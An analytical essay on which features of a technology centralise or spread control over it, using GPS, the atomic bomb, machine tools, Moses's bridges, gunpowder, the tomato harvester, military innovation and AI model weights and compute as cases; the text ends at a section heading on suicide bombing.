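# Which Features of a Technology Centralise or Spread Its Control

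## What centralised and diffuse control mean

Some technologies remain under the control of a few states or firms, while others spread to nearly anyone who wants them. Which happens depends on the answer to a question George Orwell asked about the atomic bomb in *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?"

Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and weakened every state's power over its own people. He gathered from President Truman's remarks that the bomb was so expensive, and took so much industry, that only three or four countries could make one. This worried him because he believed that expensive weapons favour despots and simple ones favour common people.

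Control depends on more than how hard a technology is to make. A country that cannot build a technology may be able to buy it, but the seller may still be able to switch it off. Control is *centralised* when few independent actors can make a technology, operate it, or block others from it. Control is *diffuse* when many independent actors can make or operate the technology and none of them can stop the rest. Even if billions of people use a technology, control of it is not diffuse if one government can cut them off.

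### Making, operating and blocking

Making a technology means having the knowledge, facilities and materials to produce a working version. Operating it means running it and deciding what it does. Blocking it means keeping someone else from making or operating it, by withholding a part, refusing a service, jamming a signal or passing a law.

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network, shows that control of a technology can be centralised even when its use is widespread. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and a receiver on the ground works out its own location from several such signals. One unit of the US Space Force, Mission Delta 31, runs the whole constellation. Mediate (2026), in *GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, a briefing from that unit, reported 32 satellites in service and more than six billion military and civil users.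 The user figure is the operator's own round number, but the order of magnitude is plausible given that EUSPA, the European Union's space agency, expects almost ten billion satellite-navigation devices to be in use by 2034, counting every country's system.

The unit that runs the satellites relies on companies to build and launch them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System* lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the contractors, and the newest satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket in April 2026, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. None of these companies decides what the satellites do in orbit. The US government doesn't charge civilians for the signal. Its page *United States Policy* sets out open access to the information needed to build user equipment, so any competent electronics firm can design a receiver.

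The United States has changed how it blocks access to GPS. Until May 2000 the government deliberately degraded the public signal through a feature called Selective Availability. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, told civilian users that they would now be able to pinpoint locations up to ten times more accurately. The government's page *Selective Availability* explains that the feature affected the whole world at once and could not single out a region. The military developed ways to deny the signal regionally instead, and in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. Current policy is to jam hostile users on the battlefield without disrupting civilian service elsewhere. The United States can therefore still block the signal, and everyone else's access depends on the law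 and policy of that one government.

China, Russia and Europe have built their own satellite navigation networks, although they could have used GPS for free. BBC Science Focus' *Why the US keeps paying $2bn a year to keep GPS free* estimates that GPS costs American taxpayers about $2 billion a year. EUSPA's *EO and GNSS Market Report* (2024) describes the European system, Galileo, as giving Europe "independence" from the other systems while remaining interoperable with them. Since the American signal is free, it is hard to see what that independence could be other than protection against being blocked.

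### Among states, among firms, and within a state

Whether control of a technology is centralised also depends on which holders are counted. The answer may change if one asks how many governments have the technology, how many companies have it, or whether anybody in a country has it apart from the government.

Many states can hold a technology while control of it remains central within each one. The clearest case is the atomic bomb as Orwell described it. He expected the Russians to have it within a few years, and foresaw two or three super-states, each with the bomb and none able to conquer the others. He also expected it to rob the people living under those states of all power to revolt. The bomb's spread from one state to three would not let the citizens of any of them do anything more than before.

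Suppose that all thirty firms that make a product are in one country. A buyer in that country sees a competitive market, but a foreign government faces something closer to a monopoly, because one set of export rules binds all thirty firms. Whether control of the product is centralised therefore depends on whether one is counting firms or governments.

### Two measures

The simplest measure is the number of independent controllers, meaning actors who could make or operate the technology without anyone else's consent. This count suits cases where possession alone matters, but it treats very large and very small actors alike.

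Economists deal with size through the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Albert Hirschman proposed a version of it in 1945, the year of his book on trade as an instrument of state power, and Orris Herfindahl arrived at a close relative in a 1950 dissertation on the steel industry. The recipe, in the form that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives, is to square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

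HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The index is close to zero when many small firms share the market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Four firms with 25 percent each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, the score is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of *equal* firms that would produce the same score, which is more informative than the actual number of firms, four in both markets.

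| Shares (percent) | Count | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 4 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

So a market with one dominant firm and three small ones is slightly more concentrated than a market with two equal firms.

The American competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold for presuming a merger illegal at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of four equal firms scores exactly 2,500, so it did not exceed the old threshold but is well above the new one. These thresholds are conventions for policing mergers and do not come from a theory of who can stop whom, so they should not carry much weight outside competition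 law.

Of the 32 GPS satellites in service, Lockheed Martin built 21 and Boeing 11, according to Mediate's tally of satellites by series combined with Air & Space Forces Magazine's list of contractors. The index is therefore about 5,490 for makers, compared with 10,000 for operators. But shares of what already exists can be a poor guide to who can make more. The figure for makers understates the concentration of current production, because Boeing's satellites belong to an older series and only Lockheed Martin builds the current ones.

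The index has two other limits. It measures shares of a quantity, and for many technologies the obvious quantity is the wrong one. A state with one percent of the world's nuclear warheads, for example, has much more than one percent of the power to destroy a city. The index also depends on how the market is defined. If five firms have 20 percent each but serve separate regions, and nobody can buy from another region, every customer faces a monopoly, even though the firms look like competitors when the regions are counted as one market.

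### Shared suppliers

Both measures assume that the controllers are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the five equal firms in the table all need a component that only one company in the world sells. While deliveries continue, each firm makes its own decisions about price and product. But if the supplier stops selling, all five must stop production, and if it attaches conditions, all five must accept them or close. Measured by who can block the industry, there is therefore only one controller. If the supplier's government can forbid the sales, that government has a veto over the industry, even if it owns no factories in it.

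A *chokepoint* is a necessary input that few suppliers provide, so they or their governments can withhold it. The GPS satellites, which the US Space Force runs, are an example. Many firms make GPS receivers, but a receiver that reads only the GPS signal is useless without the satellites.

Dependence comes in degrees. A receiver that also reads Galileo's signal would keep working if GPS were lost. A firm with two years of components in its warehouse has two years to find or build an alternative. Dependence also varies with whether the user needs the input continuously or buys a machine that keeps working after delivery. The owner of a satellite can end its service immediately, but the seller of a machine can usually withhold only the next machine or spare parts. A fair count of independent controllers therefore requires tracing each necessary input to its source and estimating how long it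 would take to replace. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that, among countries that want their own AI capacity, rules about where data must be stored can make a country look more autonomous than it is, because real autonomy depends on who owns the hardware, where it is located and who supplies it.

### The features

Orwell's short essay already mixes several explanations of why the bomb would stay in few hands: its expense, the industrial plant behind it, and the secrets that Truman would not hand to the Soviet Union. These are separate properties, and a technology can have one without the others. The candidates are:

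- Capital intensity is the amount of plant and equipment that a producer needs per unit of output, which differs from the *entry cost*, the total outlay an actor must make before it has a working version at all.
- Scale economies are a fall in average cost as one producer makes more, and at the extreme they lead to a natural monopoly, a market that one producer can supply more cheaply than two or more could.
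- Secrecy is the deliberate withholding of the knowledge that others would need, and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that passes through practice and contact and that nobody can fully write down, can have the same effect without anyone intending it.
- Dual use means having both civilian and military or harmful uses, as GPS does.
- Danger is the harm that an accident or a malicious user could cause, which gives governments a reason to restrict who may have the technology.
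- Scarce inputs are materials, machines or skills that few suppliers can provide, and they become chokepoints when a technology cannot do without them.

### Training, running, weights and compute

Artificial intelligence has its own terms for making and operating, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them in ways that most people in the field would accept.

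An AI *model* of the current kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which represent the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. In *training*, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. The first stage uses the most computing power, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds then refine the model for particular uses, and the result is stored as a file.

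*Inference* means running the model to compute an output from an input, using the weights it has already learned. Like training, this requires chips, and "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more of them. *Compute* means the chips, software and data centres that training and inference require, or the number of calculations involved. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given date.

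Training an AI model is thus making it, and running it is operating it. How easily different people can do the two depends on who has the file containing the model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers must send it their requests, and it can turn any of them away. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anybody can download. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can then run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes such models as one of the main routes to AI capacity for poorer countries that cannot train leading models themselves, but adds that the same openness lets users remove the safeguards. A developer may also accidentally lose the power to block users. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers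 and others case by case, and that the file was circulating publicly a week later.

The same paper distinguishes four things companies mean when they promise to "democratise" AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits or its governance. Use and development correspond roughly to operating and making. Governance includes deciding whom to block, and Seger and colleagues point out that spreading it can conflict with spreading access. The public might choose to restrict access to a dangerous system, which would leave control of the system concentrated even though control over the decision had spread. The paper's example is a drug-discovery tool that could also find new toxins. A single authorised operator might run it while the medicines still reached everyone.

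People can still be blocked from using an open-weight model, because they need chips to run it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* reports a census of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out, which found most of the advanced capacity in a small number of countries. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" whose hardware mainly serves to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls, sanctions and the concentration of cloud platforms as evidence that outsiders restrict access to this hardware. A user in the Compute Desert can download an open model's weights, but to run a large model they will probably have to rent chips abroad from a company that can close their account.

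## The argument that a technology's properties decide who controls it

Orwell thought that the price of a weapon largely settles who will hold power. Other writers have argued in the same way about factories, railways and power stations, often from properties other than price. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology has a certain feature, such as a high entry cost.
2. The feature limits who can make or run the technology.
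3. Whoever can make or run the technology controls it.
4. Control of the technology carries over into wider power over workers, citizens or other states.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Lockheed Martin, for instance, can build GPS satellites but does not control them.

The argument is related to *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and then moulds society to fit. The four premises leave open why a technology has its features, so they need only the second half of this view, and only a weak version of it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) called the opposite extreme the social determination of technology, the view that only the surrounding social and economic system matters. Winner thought this view was a useful corrective but wrong if taken literally, because it would imply that once we know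 who was powerful when a technology appeared, we have nothing more to learn from the technology itself.

Predictions about the political effects of inventions have often been wrong. Winner lists the factory, the car, the telephone, radio and television among the technologies that enthusiasts had called democratising. By 1945 Orwell had concluded that radio, which people once expected to bring nations together, had helped to insulate them from one another.

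### Mills, weapons and pyramids

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, answered anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority in *On Authority* (1872). He asked them to suppose that the revolution had already happened and that the workers owned the mills. He argued that cotton would still have to pass through at least six operations to become thread, mostly in different rooms. The machines would still run on steam, so everybody would still have to keep the same hours. Railway workers would need somebody to settle how the trains ran, or there would be accidents. On a ship in danger, everyone's life would depend on instant obedience to one person.

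Engels used "authority" broadly to mean the imposition of one will on another, including by majority vote. This makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. A steam engine requires workers to keep the same hours, but they can choose those hours by voting. Of his examples, only the ship requires one person to decide. The mill and the railway show that people must coordinate to operate some technologies, but many people can share control of that coordination.

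Orwell was concerned with making weapons rather than operating them. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic ones. He expected exceptions, and he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He inferred the form of government directly from the cost of a weapon, so his rule holds only if all four premises are true.

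The American critic Lewis Mumford argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. He used "democratic technics" to mean small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer, which achieves little at any one time but survives because it is widespread and requires little. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies and military armies. The serious weakness of these armies was that the people in them could disobey. Mumford thought that automation was now removing this weakness, and he called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the age.

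Mumford doesn't help much in predicting which inventions will centralise control. He denied that the danger came from any specific invention, and he traced the compulsions behind authoritarian technics to a time before the wheel. His two categories therefore mostly describe ways of organising people. He is more useful for explaining why people tolerate central control. He argued that the modern system offers "a magnificent bribe" by sharing its goods widely, and that people who receive them give up their say over how the system runs. GPS has the same structure, with billions of users and a single operator, although its users seem to have given up little.

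### Required or compatible, internal or external

When somebody claims that a technology goes with a political arrangement, the claim can mean several things. Winner separated them with two distinctions.

A technology *requires* an arrangement if it could not work without it, just as a car could not move without wheels. The necessity is practical rather than logical, since a ship with five captains is logically possible. A technology is *strongly compatible* with an arrangement if it fits that arrangement well but could also work under a different one. An arrangement is *internal* if it holds among the people who run the technology, and *external* if it holds in the society around them.

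Putting the two distinctions together gives a grid:

| | Internal to the technical system | External to it |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Atomic bomb: a rigid chain of command | Nuclear power: an authoritarian society, according to some of its opponents |
| Strongly compatible | Railways: a central hierarchy of managers | Solar power: a decentralised, democratic society, according to its advocates |

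The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest case. He argued that because the bomb is so lethal, any state that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must keep it under a rigid hierarchy that shuts out unpredictable influences. This seems right about command within each state.

Railways are harder to place, but the lower row is the cautious choice. Engels would have put them in the top row, and so would the business historian Alfred Chandler, whose work Winner discusses at length. Chandler found that small family firms could not run railways in most cases, because safe and regular traffic over long distances needed layers of managers to supervise and coordinate it. Winner accepted that large technical systems are highly compatible with hierarchy, but he left open whether they require it. He noted that other people cited Swedish car-assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia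 as evidence that they do not.

Some argue that it makes technical sense to build solar power in many small units, which local communities can understand and manage. Winner doubted that this would be enough, and expected the results to depend on the particular hardware and institutions. 4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) cites China's fast-growing solar and battery industries as a reason not to assume that renewable energy brings democracy. However, one undemocratic country with many solar panels cannot refute the claim that solar power is compatible with democracy, because claims of compatibility allow for exceptions. Such claims are hard to test for the same reason. Supporting one would require comparing many countries and showing that the political arrangement is more common in those that use the technology.

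### Features that people chose

If people choose a technology's features, perhaps the explanation of who controls it should start with those people. The historian David Noble argued this from a study of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape.

Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, compared two ways to automate machine tools. General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its motions on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical copies. Under *numerical control*, engineers turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so the machinist no longer supplied the knowledge of how to make the part.

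One management consultant wrote in 1952 that record-playback made automation possible even for the job shop, a small workshop that does short runs of varied work. But the US Air Force wanted complex parts for fast aircraft and backed numerical control. According to Noble, the military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the air force committed to pay for more than a hundred in its contractors' factories. Toolmakers then competed to meet its performance specifications and had no incentive to build cheap machines.

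The air force also pushed for a single programming language, APT, that could steer a cutting tool along as many as five axes. APT needed bigger computers and more skilled programmers than the simpler languages that many aircraft companies had already written for themselves. Smaller firms, which made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971, found the machines too expensive and the software too difficult.

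British experience fits the idea that the air force created its own market. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The firms abandoned all four when the expected customers did not appear. This evidence is only suggestive, because Britain differed from the United States in many other ways.

The case that numerical control shut out small firms is weaker over a longer period. The Society for the History of Technology records a "distinctly polarized reception" for Noble's later book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984). Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, debated the book with Fallows in *The New York Review of Books*. He described numerical control as "the jobshop's tool" and said large aerospace organisations accounted for under 10 percent of installations. Both men could be right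 about their own periods, because computers became far cheaper in between. In that case, the air force's choices raised the cost of entry for perhaps twenty years before it fell.

I don't think Noble's evidence defeats the argument from features. A full account needs both the air force's choices, which explain why the machines were expensive, and the expense, which explains why small firms went without them. Winner observed that people have the most choice when a technology first appears, and much less once money, equipment and habits have built up around one design. Some features also leave designers no choice. For example, nobody has found a way to make an atomic bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. So Noble's objection is strongest where a workable alternative existed before people committed to one design, as it did with machine tools.

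### Pooling money and finding allies

A feature that stops one outsider from getting a technology may not stop several acting together. No small European country would have built a satellite navigation network alone, but European countries together built Galileo. Small farmers can share a harvester that none of them could afford alone. Outsiders can also get help from someone who already has the technology. Orwell himself wrote that even the poorest nations could always get rifles from somewhere. France sent the American revolutionaries muskets, gunpowder and eventually a fleet.

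Pooling adds fewer independent controllers than the number of countries that take part. Galileo serves many countries but is one network, and each country that helped pay for it depends on joint decisions with the others. A state that relies on an ally's weapons can lose them if the ally changes its mind. High entry costs therefore still limit the number of working projects, even when they fail to keep a particular country out. Pooling also overcomes expense better than other barriers. Ten countries can together fund a project that none could afford alone, but their combined budget may not help them discover secret knowledge that they all lack.

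### Law, ownership and Moses's bridges

Law can give control of a technology to someone who neither makes it nor runs it. A government can forbid a factory's owner to sell abroad, or require a licence before anyone starts a reactor. Contracts can have a similar effect. The aircraft companies in Noble's history operated their own machine tools, but their managers enforced exclusive use of APT to win air force contracts.

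A long dispute about some bridges near New York concerns whether a technology's physical form has any effect of its own, apart from the law. Robert Moses built many of the city's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. Winner, relying on a 1974 biography by Robert Caro, wrote that Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Some overpasses cleared the kerb by only nine feet. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach.

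The sociologist Bernward Joerges thought the story was largely a myth. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), he traced it to two interviews, one with a former engineer of Moses's and one with a regional planner recalling the bridges almost half a century after they were built. Parkways throughout the United States, with one exception near Washington, already excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Other roads also led to the beaches. American civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no good reason.

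Later measurements support part of the story. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on one of Moses's parkways with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that those on Moses's parkway were substantially lower. The general ban on buses cannot explain this difference, because it covered the other parkways too. But the low clearances don't establish a motive, which remains uncertain. Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* casts doubt on the bridge story, though it describes ample evidence of Moses's bigotry, as well as the splendid public pool he built in Harlem. The bridges probably kept out fewer people than Winner believed.

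Joerges concluded from the case that the power of a built thing lies in the rights that people attach to it, such as who may use it, and only rarely in its shape. This was mostly true of the bridges while the ban on buses was in force, since taller bridges would not have let buses in. But legislators can repeal a ban quickly, and the low bridges would remain, so shape matters most when the rules change.

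Most of Winner's claims do not depend on the Moses example. In another of his examples, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on new moulding machines for his Chicago foundry, to get rid of skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. Winner also pointed out that buildings, buses and pavements had excluded disabled people for decades without anyone intending it. His claims about the atomic bomb and his two distinctions do not depend on Moses either. He had used the bridges to illustrate technologies with flexible designs, and the bomb to illustrate inflexible ones.

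Even where law overrides ownership, a technology's features still matter because they affect how easily a government can enforce the law. Officials can inspect five large plants much more easily than five million workshops. A state can therefore regulate a technology that only a few firms can make. Regulation moves control from those firms to the state, but may not spread it more widely.

### From the plant to the polity

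Authority inside a factory or a missile base might not spread to the rest of society. Engels treated the organisation of society at large as a separate question from that of the mill, and Winner noted that Americans had long been comfortable with the idea that "democracy stops at the factory gates". Winner's own evidence that authority spreads was weak. He cited a study of American business leaders who were impatient with "one man, one vote" and saw the firm as a model for government, but he admitted that its findings were far from conclusive. He also cited predictions that guarding plutonium would erode civil liberties. The United States, Britain and France have all had atomic bombs for decades and still hold competitive elections, so strict command over a weapon can coexist with democracy in the rest of society.

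Coal provides a better test, because many countries with different politics depended on it. 4TU.Ethics compares two books on the subject. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argued that the industrial economies of Europe and North America relied so heavily on coal that miners, railway workers and dockers could halt them by blocking its supply, and that workers used this power to win the vote for men, legal recognition for unions and the eight-hour day. But in *Carbon Technocracy* (2022), Victor Seow showed that East Asian states also industrialised on coal without following that path. The Chinese mining city of Fushun passed from Japanese imperial to Nationalist to Communist control, and all three regimes used its coal for centrally planned state goals.

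Within about a decade, British miners won and lost the power to put pressure on governments by withholding coal. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 led to the fall of a Conservative government. They were still mining the same fuel in 1984, but another Conservative government had built up coal stocks and had enough oil and nuclear capacity to hold out, and it defeated them. Control of a technology therefore gives wider power when other people can neither replace what the controllers withhold nor force them to supply it. Whether the controllers can be forced depends more on politics than on the technology.

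### Gunpowder

Orwell supported his rule largely with the example of the flintlock musket. It was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, and scores of countries could produce it. With rifles, Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians and Moroccans could all fight for their independence, and some of them won.

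Historians of the *military revolution* in early modern Europe give a nearly opposite account of gunpowder. Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that cannon helped kings against their nobles. A baron behind high stone walls could once defy his king for months, but siege guns could bring the walls down, and a king could afford more of them than a baron could. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) describes how defenders responded with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, from which their guns could cover every approach. These fortresses were very expensive, and capturing one could take a large army many months. Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that paying for armies to fight such wars led rulers to build up the taxes, borrowing and administration that became the modern state.

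Historians dispute the direction of cause. Jeremy Black, for example, has argued that in many places stronger governments came first and could then afford the larger armies. Even so, a weapon that only a rich government could use in large numbers seems unlikely to have favoured the common people.

Frederick the Great's Prussian infantry carried flintlocks, so Orwell's rule can't be rescued by arguing that cannon centralised power first and the flintlock spread it later. Muskets were cheap but inaccurate, and infantry used them best by firing together in drilled ranks. That took officers, pay, food and months of practice, so raising a regiment usually required a state, even if a village could afford the muskets.

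Revolutionaries also depended on states, even though the musket was a simple weapon. The Parisians who stormed the Bastille in 1789 had taken muskets from a royal store and went to the fortress for powder. At Yorktown in 1781, American and French troops trapped a British army while French warships, among the most expensive and complex weapons of the century, kept help from reaching it by sea.

*Giving up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, claims that Japan's Tokugawa rulers turned from firearms back to the sword. Writers on technology sometimes cite this case as proof that a society can simply refuse an invention. Joerges warns against relying on it, because a specialist reviewer, Conrad Totman, found that the evidence did not show that the rulers intended to give up firearms or that they did so.

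It is hard to say whether gunpowder centralised control, because gunpowder has no single entry cost. A musket, a siege train, a fortress and a standing army all use it, but they differ enormously in cost and in the number of people they need. The task matters too. Winner remarked that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Similarly, villagers can do a good deal to hinder an occupation with muskets and local knowledge, but a government that wants to capture a fortified city needs heavy guns, engineers, thousands of soldiers and the taxes to pay for them. The features that predict control are those of everything an actor needs for a particular task, and the invention the technology is named after may be the cheapest part.

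## Capital intensity and the cost of entry

People who call a technology "capital-intensive" often mean only that it costs a lot. They may mean any of three properties, and a technology can have one without the other two.

Rooftop solar power has high *capital intensity* in the strict sense, because it takes a lot of equipment per unit of output. Sunlight is free and panels need little labour, so equipment accounts for nearly all the cost of the electricity. But a household can start with a panel or two and add more later.

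A new medicine has a high *entry cost*, the total spent before there is a working version. Common estimates are a billion dollars or more when they include the cost of drugs that fail. Most of this money goes to researchers and clinical trials, and the factory that makes the pills may be modest. The developer pays in stages and can stop development or sell the drug after any trial.

*Indivisibility* means that a smaller or partial version of a technology is useless, so an actor cannot start small. An indivisible technology can still be cheap. A two-way radio is useless without a second one, but a pair costs little and needs no industrial plant to operate.

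Of capital intensity, indivisibility and entry cost, only entry cost keeps actors out. Millions of households generate solar power even though it is capital-intensive, and people buy radios even though they can't buy them in parts. How many actors an entry cost excludes depends on how much each can raise. Indivisibility matters here because an actor that can't build in stages has to raise the money faster. Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion and a country can spare $500 million a year. If the country can build the weapon in stages, it will have it in twenty years. If it must pay within four years, it needs $2.5 billion a year and has to borrow, find partners or give up.

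### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester, which Winner describes, combined all three properties on a small scale. University of California researchers worked on it from the late 1940s. It cut the plants and shook off the fruit in a single pass along the row, replacing crews of pickers who had gone through the fields three or four times. Each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the total crop grew substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

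Winner thought machines of this size and price were compatible only with highly concentrated growing. The arithmetic supports him, though the machine's size matters more than its price. He cites studies that put the saving over hand-picking at five to seven dollars a ton. At that rate, a $50,000 harvester pays for itself after roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons. At 20 tons an acre, close to California's average yield at the time, a grower with 40 acres would need between nine and thirteen harvests to recover the price, while a grower with 350 acres would need one or two. Many small growers could probably have borrowed $50,000, but they didn't grow enough tomatoes to justify buying a whole harvester.

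Californian growers' labour supply also changed in the same years. Until the end of 1964, the Bracero Program, an agreement between the United States and Mexico, supplied them with Mexican contract workers, who did most of the tomato picking. Manufacturers were already selling harvesters by then, and breeders had produced a tomato tough enough for machine picking, but machines picked under 5 percent of the 1964 crop. By 1968 they picked about 95 percent. The end of the programme is the obvious explanation for the timing of the switch to machines.

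The total number of farms in the United States also fell by a little over a quarter between 1964 and 1974. The number of tomato growers fell by 85 percent, so the general trend can explain only part of their decline. The most likely explanation is that the harvester drove out most of the small growers, but only once hand-picking had become difficult. If pickers had remained plentiful, many of the 4,000 growers might have stayed in business for years. This could have happened without anyone wanting fewer growers, and Winner notes that William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared the machine's developers of that aim.

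Even after this decline, control of tomato growing was widely spread. Six hundred equal growers would score about 17 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, which goes up to 10,000, and none of them could have stopped the others from growing tomatoes. An entry cost of $50,000 can put thousands of small producers out of business and still leave too many large ones for any of them to control the industry.

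### Money and organisation

A farmer who could afford a harvester could use it the same season, but armed forces often cannot use a new weapon that quickly, because they first have to retrain people and rearrange careers. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Horowitz (2010) argues that the spread of military innovations depends on both money and the ability to reorganise. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

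*Financial intensity* is the money and other resources an actor needs to adopt an innovation. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, distinguishes it from capital intensity because it covers all the resources required, not only capital. It is therefore close to entry cost. He judges it mainly by the hardware's unit cost, but also by whether the technology has civilian uses, since commercial demand makes a technology easier to obtain.

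*Organisational capital* is an organisation's ability to change how it works. In an armed force it consists of doctrine, education and training. Horowitz estimates it from three indicators:

- Critical task focus is how an organisation defines its main job. One that defines the job by a goal should adapt more easily than one that defines it by a method. The US Army in Vietnam was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it struggled to learn counterinsurgency.
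- Experimentation is how much the organisation spends on trying out new methods.
- Organisational age matters because older bodies accumulate layers of command and people whose status depends on the old methods. For states, Horowitz counts the years since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war.

The aircraft carrier shows that money is not enough to make good use of a new technology. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was so devoted to battleships that it used carriers mainly for planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and attack on its own.

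Horowitz chose four cases that differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* gives his ratings:

| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organisational capital required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Many states able to build them relied on alliance with the United States |
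| Battlefleets around 1900 | Medium | Medium | Germany, with no large old fleet to replace, gained on Britain |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Some newer groups adopted it, while leading older groups mostly did not |

Horowitz concludes that expensive innovations favour states that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that require organisational upheaval can work against those states, because their bureaucracies are rigid, and can help smaller, more flexible actors. Such innovations also give the first adopter a longer lead.

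The rating of nuclear weapons depends on their destructive power, because even a crude bomb gives a state enormous leverage without much skill in using it, whereas a badly run carrier is mostly a target. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes Horowitz's observation that a state "can invest gradually over time in a nuclear program", which it cannot do with a battleship or carrier. He expected the cost of a bomb to fall as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, which would let in new adopters. In the terms used above, the bomb's entry cost is high but fairly divisible over time.

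The evidence on carriers depends heavily on what counts as adopting carrier warfare. Yale Review of International Studies criticises Horowitz's standard, which required something like a full American carrier group and so excluded France's large carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*. A lower standard would make carrier warfare look less exclusive. China's progress has also weakened the case for exclusivity. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, wrote that the Soviet Union had tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. China commissioned its third carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025, so organisational difficulty seems to have delayed a rich and determined state without keeping it out.

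The Yale Review of International Studies also objects that the theory leaves out demand. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite being one of the poorest countries in the world. South Korea gave up its nuclear programme once it had American protection. Horowitz had anticipated this objection and answered that demand may explain who tries to adopt an innovation but not who succeeds. That answer is reasonable for failed attempts, but it doesn't help much when a state never tries, because observers may not be able to tell whether the state was incapable or uninterested.

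### The dispute over suicide bombing

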